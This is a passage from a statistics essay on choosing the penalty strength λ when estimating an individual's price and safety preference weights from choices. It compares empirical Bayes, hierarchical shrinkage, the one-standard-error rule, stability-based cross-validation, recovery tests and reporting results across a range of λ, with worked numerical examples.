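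That is a good reason to use the formula for prediction, but a weaker one for using it to learn the weights. If the two rules choose a similar λ, empirical Bayes has the same faults as cross-validation. If they choose different values, the predictions are too insensitive to λ to show which is better. Varin and Firth knew the true strengths in their simulations but reported only predictive accuracy.

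The price-and-safety data have no shared items, so the formula doesn't apply, but the integral is easy to compute numerically. The marginal likelihood peaks at λ ≈ 0.38, where the price weight is 1.35, the safety weight is 1.21 and their ratio is 0.90. If the person had taken the less safe option once, this λ would rise only to about 0.73, while the λ chosen by cross-validation would jump from the bottom of its grid to 2.

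Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, help to explain the difference. They prove that the marginal likelihood is equivalent to cross-validation averaged over every possible size of held-out set. Empirical Bayes therefore also chooses λ by how well the model predicts, but the test is harder because it includes predictions made from one or two choices, or from none. A tiny λ makes the model almost certain after a single price choice, so the 20 choices of the more expensive option greatly lower the marginal likelihood.

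The rule's assumption about the weights is also doubtful here. The price weight alone would give λ ≈ 0.52, so the rule mostly uses the size of this person's price weight to estimate how large their safety weight could be, and nothing about the person justifies that. The peak also doesn't single out one value of λ, because the marginal likelihood is still about 80% of its maximum at both λ = 0.1 and λ = 1.

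### Shrinking toward other people

It makes more sense to treat many people's safety weights as draws from one distribution than to treat one person's safety and price weights that way. The penalty then becomes (λ/2) Σ(wₖ − μₖ)², where μₖ is the average weight on attribute k in the population. Suppose both averages are 1. At λ = 1, the ratio of safety to price is 1.0, and the person's safety weight is 1.40, compared with 0.67 when the penalty pulls toward zero. As λ rises from 0.01 to 10, the ratio falls from 3.0 to 0.85, a factor of 3.5 instead of 27. A strong penalty now pulls the weights toward those of an average person instead of toward indifference, so a poor choice of λ does less damage.

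Hierarchical Bayes estimates the averages and the spread of the weights from everyone's choices at once. Liu and Zhang give the approximate result, which for a single weight is

estimate = (1 − B) · own estimate + B · μ, with B = 1/(1 + vI)

Here v is the variance of the weight across people and I is the information in the person's own choices. If v is 1, B is about 6% for the price weight and about 72% for a safety weight near 1, so the safety estimate mostly describes other people.

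This guess is reasonable for most people but bad for those with unusual values. Someone with a true safety weight of 4 has a 96% probability of taking the safer option both times. If they do, their estimate at λ = 1 is 1.40, the same as for everyone else who took the safer option twice.

Common shrinkage methods minimise the average error over everyone, which can leave large errors for outliers. Giacomini, Lee and Sarpietro (2023) discuss this as the "tyranny of the majority" in *Individual Shrinkage for Random Effects*. Their model concerns repeated measurements, such as a worker's earnings, but the same arithmetic applies to inferred utilities. Suppose a person's average has a noise variance of 1, and the analyst assumes that people's true values also have a variance of 1. The best rule then keeps half of each person's distance from the mean. If one person comes from a group whose true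 values have a variance of 4, the best rule for them keeps 80%. When that person's measured average is 3 units from the mean, the first rule puts the estimate 0.9 units too close to the mean. When it is 0.5 units away, the error is only 0.15 units.

Giacomini and colleagues instead set each person's shrinkage from that person's own history. This protects outliers without assuming that everyone comes from the same distribution, but it requires a history with enough information to set the shrinkage, which two safety choices don't provide.

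The evidence from real choices is less direct. Liu and Zhang suggest that hierarchical Bayes predicted worse than the foundation model TabPFN on their yoghurt data because its normal prior distorts the estimates for atypical shoppers. Five of the 98 shoppers did account for about 91% of the gap in log-likelihood, so 15 of the 294 held-out purchases largely decided the comparison. But Liu and Zhang also tried two hierarchical models with more flexible priors, and both predicted slightly worse than the normal one, which counts against the explanation. The study also had no true weights to check the estimates against.

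Bekci, Jasin and Uichanco (2026), in *Borrowing Strength Across Stores*, estimated choice models for several hundred shops of a European clothing retailer and shrank each shop's weights toward an estimate from the other shops. They shrank the weights less for shops with more data, and less when shops differed more. To test the approach on a decision, they ranked the products by predicted revenue and measured how much of the actual revenue in later data came from the top of the list. With shrinkage, the top of the list captured 2.6 percentage points more of the revenue than with separate estimates for each shop, and 3.1 points more than with a single estimate for all of them. A retailer has more reason to trust this test than a log-likelihood because it measures what the retailer wants, though it doesn't measure whether customers are glad of what they bought.

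Someone still has to set the strength of the pull. *Form + Function* (2019), a study of product design, suggests cross-validation, which brings back the original problem. *With HB, the Goal Is NOT to Maximize Individual-Level Fit (RLH)* (2018), a web page from the survey software company Sawtooth Software, gives an example in which prior variances of 0.05, 1 and 100 predicted 52%, 58% and 55% of held-out choices. The last two variances differ a hundredfold and would imply people with very different preferences, yet their hit rates differ by only three points.

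The best strength also depends on what the estimates are for. *Multilevel and hierarchical Bayesian modeling of cosmic populations* (2019) points out that shrunken estimates vary less than the true values do. A planner who used them to count the people with a safety weight above 3 would therefore find too few, even if each estimate were the best available for that person.

### The one-standard-error rule

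Breiman and colleagues introduced the one-standard-error rule for decision trees in 1984. The analyst runs cross-validation, estimates the standard error of the best score from the variation between folds, and picks the strongest penalty whose score is within one standard error of the best. The reason, according to *Exhuming nonnegative garrote from oblivion using suitable initial estimates* (2022), is that recovering the true model requires a stronger penalty than making the best predictions. Meinshausen and Bühlmann's work on the lasso also implies this.

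How much stronger to make the penalty is a matter of convention. In simulations of causal panel data in *Data-driven model selection within the matrix completion method for causal panel data* (Heiniger, 2024), the rule gave models whose size approached the true size as the samples grew. In a simulation in *Lasso tuning through the flexible-weighted bootstrap* (2019), the rule halved the number of variables and had about the same effect as training on 23% of the data. According to that paper, very little is known about the properties of the models the rule selects.

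On the price-and-safety data, the rule chooses much too strong a penalty. The best leave-one-out loss is 51.13, with a standard error of about 5.8, so the rule accepts any loss up to 56.9. With an L2 penalty, the largest λ within that limit is about 23, which shrinks the price weight to 0.64 and the safety weight to 0.04, a safety-to-price ratio of 0.07. The fitted model gives the cheaper option a 65% chance, although the person chose it 80% of the time. With an L1 penalty, λ is about 14 and the safety weight is zero.

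The standard error is so large because people choose unpredictably, and that noise affects the measured fit at every λ. Comparing two values of λ on the same choices cancels some of the noise. In that comparison, the fit at λ = 23 is 1.8 standard errors worse than the best fit. A more basic objection is that the rule assumes it is safer to make weights too small than too large, which isn't true when estimating what a person would pay for safety.

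Information criteria also favour small models, and they don't require cross-validation folds. *Sequential Supersaturated Screening Experiments* (2026) compares the one-standard-error rule with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises each nonzero weight. In a choice model with n choices, an attribute must raise the log-likelihood by at least ½ ln n for the BIC to keep it, which is 2.3 for n = 102. Two choices involving safety can raise it by at most 1.39, so the BIC drops safety whatever the person answers. Four unanimous choices would be enough for the BIC to keep it.

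### Rules that reward stability

Stability selection, which Meinshausen and Bühlmann proposed in 2010, fits the lasso to many random halves of the data. It keeps the attributes whose weights are nonzero in a large share of the fits, such as 60% or 90%.

A random half of the price-and-safety data contains at least one of the two safety choices 75% of the time and both 25% of the time. If λ is below 0.5, one safety choice is enough for a nonzero weight, so the lasso keeps safety in 75% of the fits. If λ is between 0.5 and 1, both are needed, so it keeps safety in 25%. Price passes easily, but whether safety passes depends on λ, the required share of fits and how many safety questions the survey asked. The method also doesn't estimate the sizes of the weights it keeps, so it can't give a trade-off ratio.

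Cory-Wright and Gómez (2025), in *Stability Regularized Cross-Validation*, add stability to the predictive score itself. For each setting of the penalty, they calculate

cross-validation error + κ · instability

To measure instability, they remove one fold, refit the model, and average the absolute changes in loss over all the observations. They do this for every fold and use the largest result. They choose κ by a second, outer round of cross-validation, and κ = 0 gives ordinary cross-validation. They prove that, with high probability, the error on new data is below a limit that rises with both the cross-validation error and the instability, so if two settings have equal cross-validation error, the more stable one has the lower limit.

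They tested the method on 13 real data sets, each split ten ways into training and test data.

| Method | Change in test error, sparse regression | Change in test error, decision trees | Change in instability, sparse regression | Change in instability, decision trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability-regularised cross-validation | −5.6% | −6.8% | −8.0% | −4.2% |
| Repeated cross-validation | −3.1% | +2.7% | +1.0% | +3.6% |
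| One-standard-error rule | +4.6% | +9.7% | +40.6% | +12.4% |

All the changes are relative to ordinary five-fold cross-validation. The gains for sparse regression were 10.7% on data sets with more variables than observations and 3.2% on the rest. The one-standard-error rule, which favours simpler models, made the fits less stable and less accurate. A third alternative, which takes the most stable model among those at least as simple as the one ordinary cross-validation picks, cut instability by 27.5% in sparse regression but raised test error by 24.7%.

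The method increased the average time for sparse regression from 35 to 611 seconds. Cory-Wright and Gómez also show that, for a simple form of ridge regression, the method reduces error when the data are noisy but increases it when the signal is strong. In their simulations of this case, the error fell by up to 6% with weak signals and rose by up to 2% with strong ones.

These are useful gains in prediction, but the method measures stability in the loss rather than in the weights. In the price-and-safety data, removing one choice of the more expensive option changes the total loss by 1.63 at λ = 0.01, while removing a safety choice changes it by only 0.03. The instability score therefore barely reflects the safety weight, which is much less certain than the price weight. With leave-one-out and the values of λ tested earlier, the method still selects λ = 0.01 unless κ is almost 4. An analyst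 who cares about the ratio should measure how much it changes when choices are removed.

### Two steps, with the checks written first

Another approach uses prediction only to discard bad fits. The analyst keeps every λ whose held-out score is close to the best, then chooses among them by checking the sign, size and stability of the weights. This is useful when the validation curve is flat, because tiny differences in score don't determine which weights are chosen.

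Suppose the analyst decides in advance to keep any λ whose log-likelihood is within one unit of the best. The analyst also decides to require a positive safety weight and a ratio between 0.5 and 2, the range found in earlier studies of similar buyers. Of the five values of λ in the leave-one-out comparison, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 are close enough to the best log-likelihood, and all three give safety a positive weight. The ratio is 2.8 at 0.01, which is too high, but 1.5 at 0.1 and 0.52 at 1, so those two values remain. The analyst should say that the data and the checks give no basis for choosing between them.

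Choosing the check before seeing the results matters because almost any result can pass a check chosen afterwards. After seeing the three ratios, an analyst who likes 2.8 could cite studies of cautious parents, and one who prefers 0.52 could cite studies of people on tight budgets. Each would report a plausible fit from a check that could not have failed.

Searching for a good predictive score has the same effect. Cory-Wright and Gómez cite an experiment in which researchers picked the best of 100,000 classifiers on data with random labels. Its leave-one-out error averaged 16.8%, although no classifier can do better than 50% on random labels. Trying many plausibility checks and reporting the one that passed is a smaller version of the same search.

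The analyst should therefore write down the checks, their order and the margin for the scores before fitting anything. If no λ passes, the analyst should report that and question the choice model. A wide enough search over λ would eventually produce an acceptable ratio, but it wouldn't fix the underlying problem. Even when a fit passes, the size check doesn't independently confirm it, because the analyst used the expected range to choose the fit. If the range comes from good evidence about similar people, it is more honest to put it in the prior, where readers can see how much it contributes.

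### Testing whether known weights come back

In a recovery test, the analyst invents people with known weights, simulates their answers to the actual survey, fits the model at each λ, and chooses the λ whose fitted weights are closest to the true ones. This measures the error in the fitted weights directly, which no score on real choices can do. *Integrating behavioral experimental findings into dynamical models to inform social change interventions* (2024) similarly uses a simulated survey to see how much its estimates for individuals depend on the prior.

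The λ that does best in a recovery test depends on which people the analyst invents. For two safety choices, the expected squared errors given earlier for true weights of 0, 1, 2 and 4 average 4.8 at λ = 0.01, 2.3 at λ = 0.1, 3.6 at λ = 1 and 5.0 at λ = 10, so λ = 0.1 is best. Without the person whose weight is 4, the average is 1.7 at λ = 0.1 and 1.1 at λ = 1, and λ = 1 is best. A recovery test therefore also needs a prior, which is the list of invented people.

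It is more useful for judging the survey. For someone with a true safety weight of 1, the expected squared error at λ = 1 is 0.65 with two safety questions and would be about 0.2 with 20. Asking more questions works better across the range of people than any choice of λ.

The simulated people must also make realistic mistakes, so the analyst should include some who, like the office worker at the till, don't follow the logit model. If no λ recovers their preferences, as none recovered hers, a different penalty won't help.

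### Holding out a different kind of choice

Real data can provide a stronger test if the held-out choices differ from the ones used in fitting. The price-and-safety data contain no questions that set one unit of price against one unit of safety. Suppose the analyst now asks ten such questions, and the person takes the safer option four times.

| λ | Predicted chance of safer option | Loss on the ten new choices |
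|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 93% | 15.9 |
| 0.1 | 68% | 8.4 |
| 1 | 35% | 6.8 |
| 10 | 31% | 6.9 |

Cross-validation selected λ = 0.01, which does far worse here than the other values. The test on new choices can't distinguish λ = 1 from λ = 10, even though those fits give ratios of 0.52 and 0.11, because it depends on the difference between the two weights. A penalty that shrinks both weights can leave that difference about right.

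Adding the new choices to the fit is better still, because ten questions about the trade-off reduce the importance of λ more than any rule for choosing it. With these choices included, maximum likelihood with no penalty gives finite weights of 1.42 for price and 1.20 for safety, a safety-to-price ratio of 0.85. At λ = 1 the ratio is 0.62. Without the new choices, moving λ from 0 to 1 changed the ratio from infinity to 0.52.

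This is still a test of choices, so it can't detect a temptation that affects the old and new questions alike. It also works only when the analyst can collect more data.

### Reporting a range of λ

When the analyst can't ask more questions, they can report the weights for a range of λ to show readers which results depend on it. Glickman recommends fitting several kinds of penalty over a sensible grid of strengths. If the results agree, the conclusion is robust. If they disagree, the analyst should look for influential observations or weak links in the data. He also asks analysts to report how they chose the strength and how they treated the uncertainty in that choice.

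The range needs a justification, because a wide enough range allows almost any ratio. Translating λ into q lets readers decide which values are believable. For the price-and-safety data, an analyst could report that the ratio of safety to price is 0.52 if one choice makes a repeat 60% likely, 1.1 if 75% likely, and 2.0 if 90% likely. The report should also give the held-out score and the uncertainty in the weights for each λ.

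A planner can then check whether a decision changes within the range. A road barrier that costs 0.4 units of price per unit of safety is worth building for anyone whose q is above about 0.57. One that costs 2 units is worth building only if q is above 0.9, so a planner who builds it based on these 102 choices is relying on that belief.
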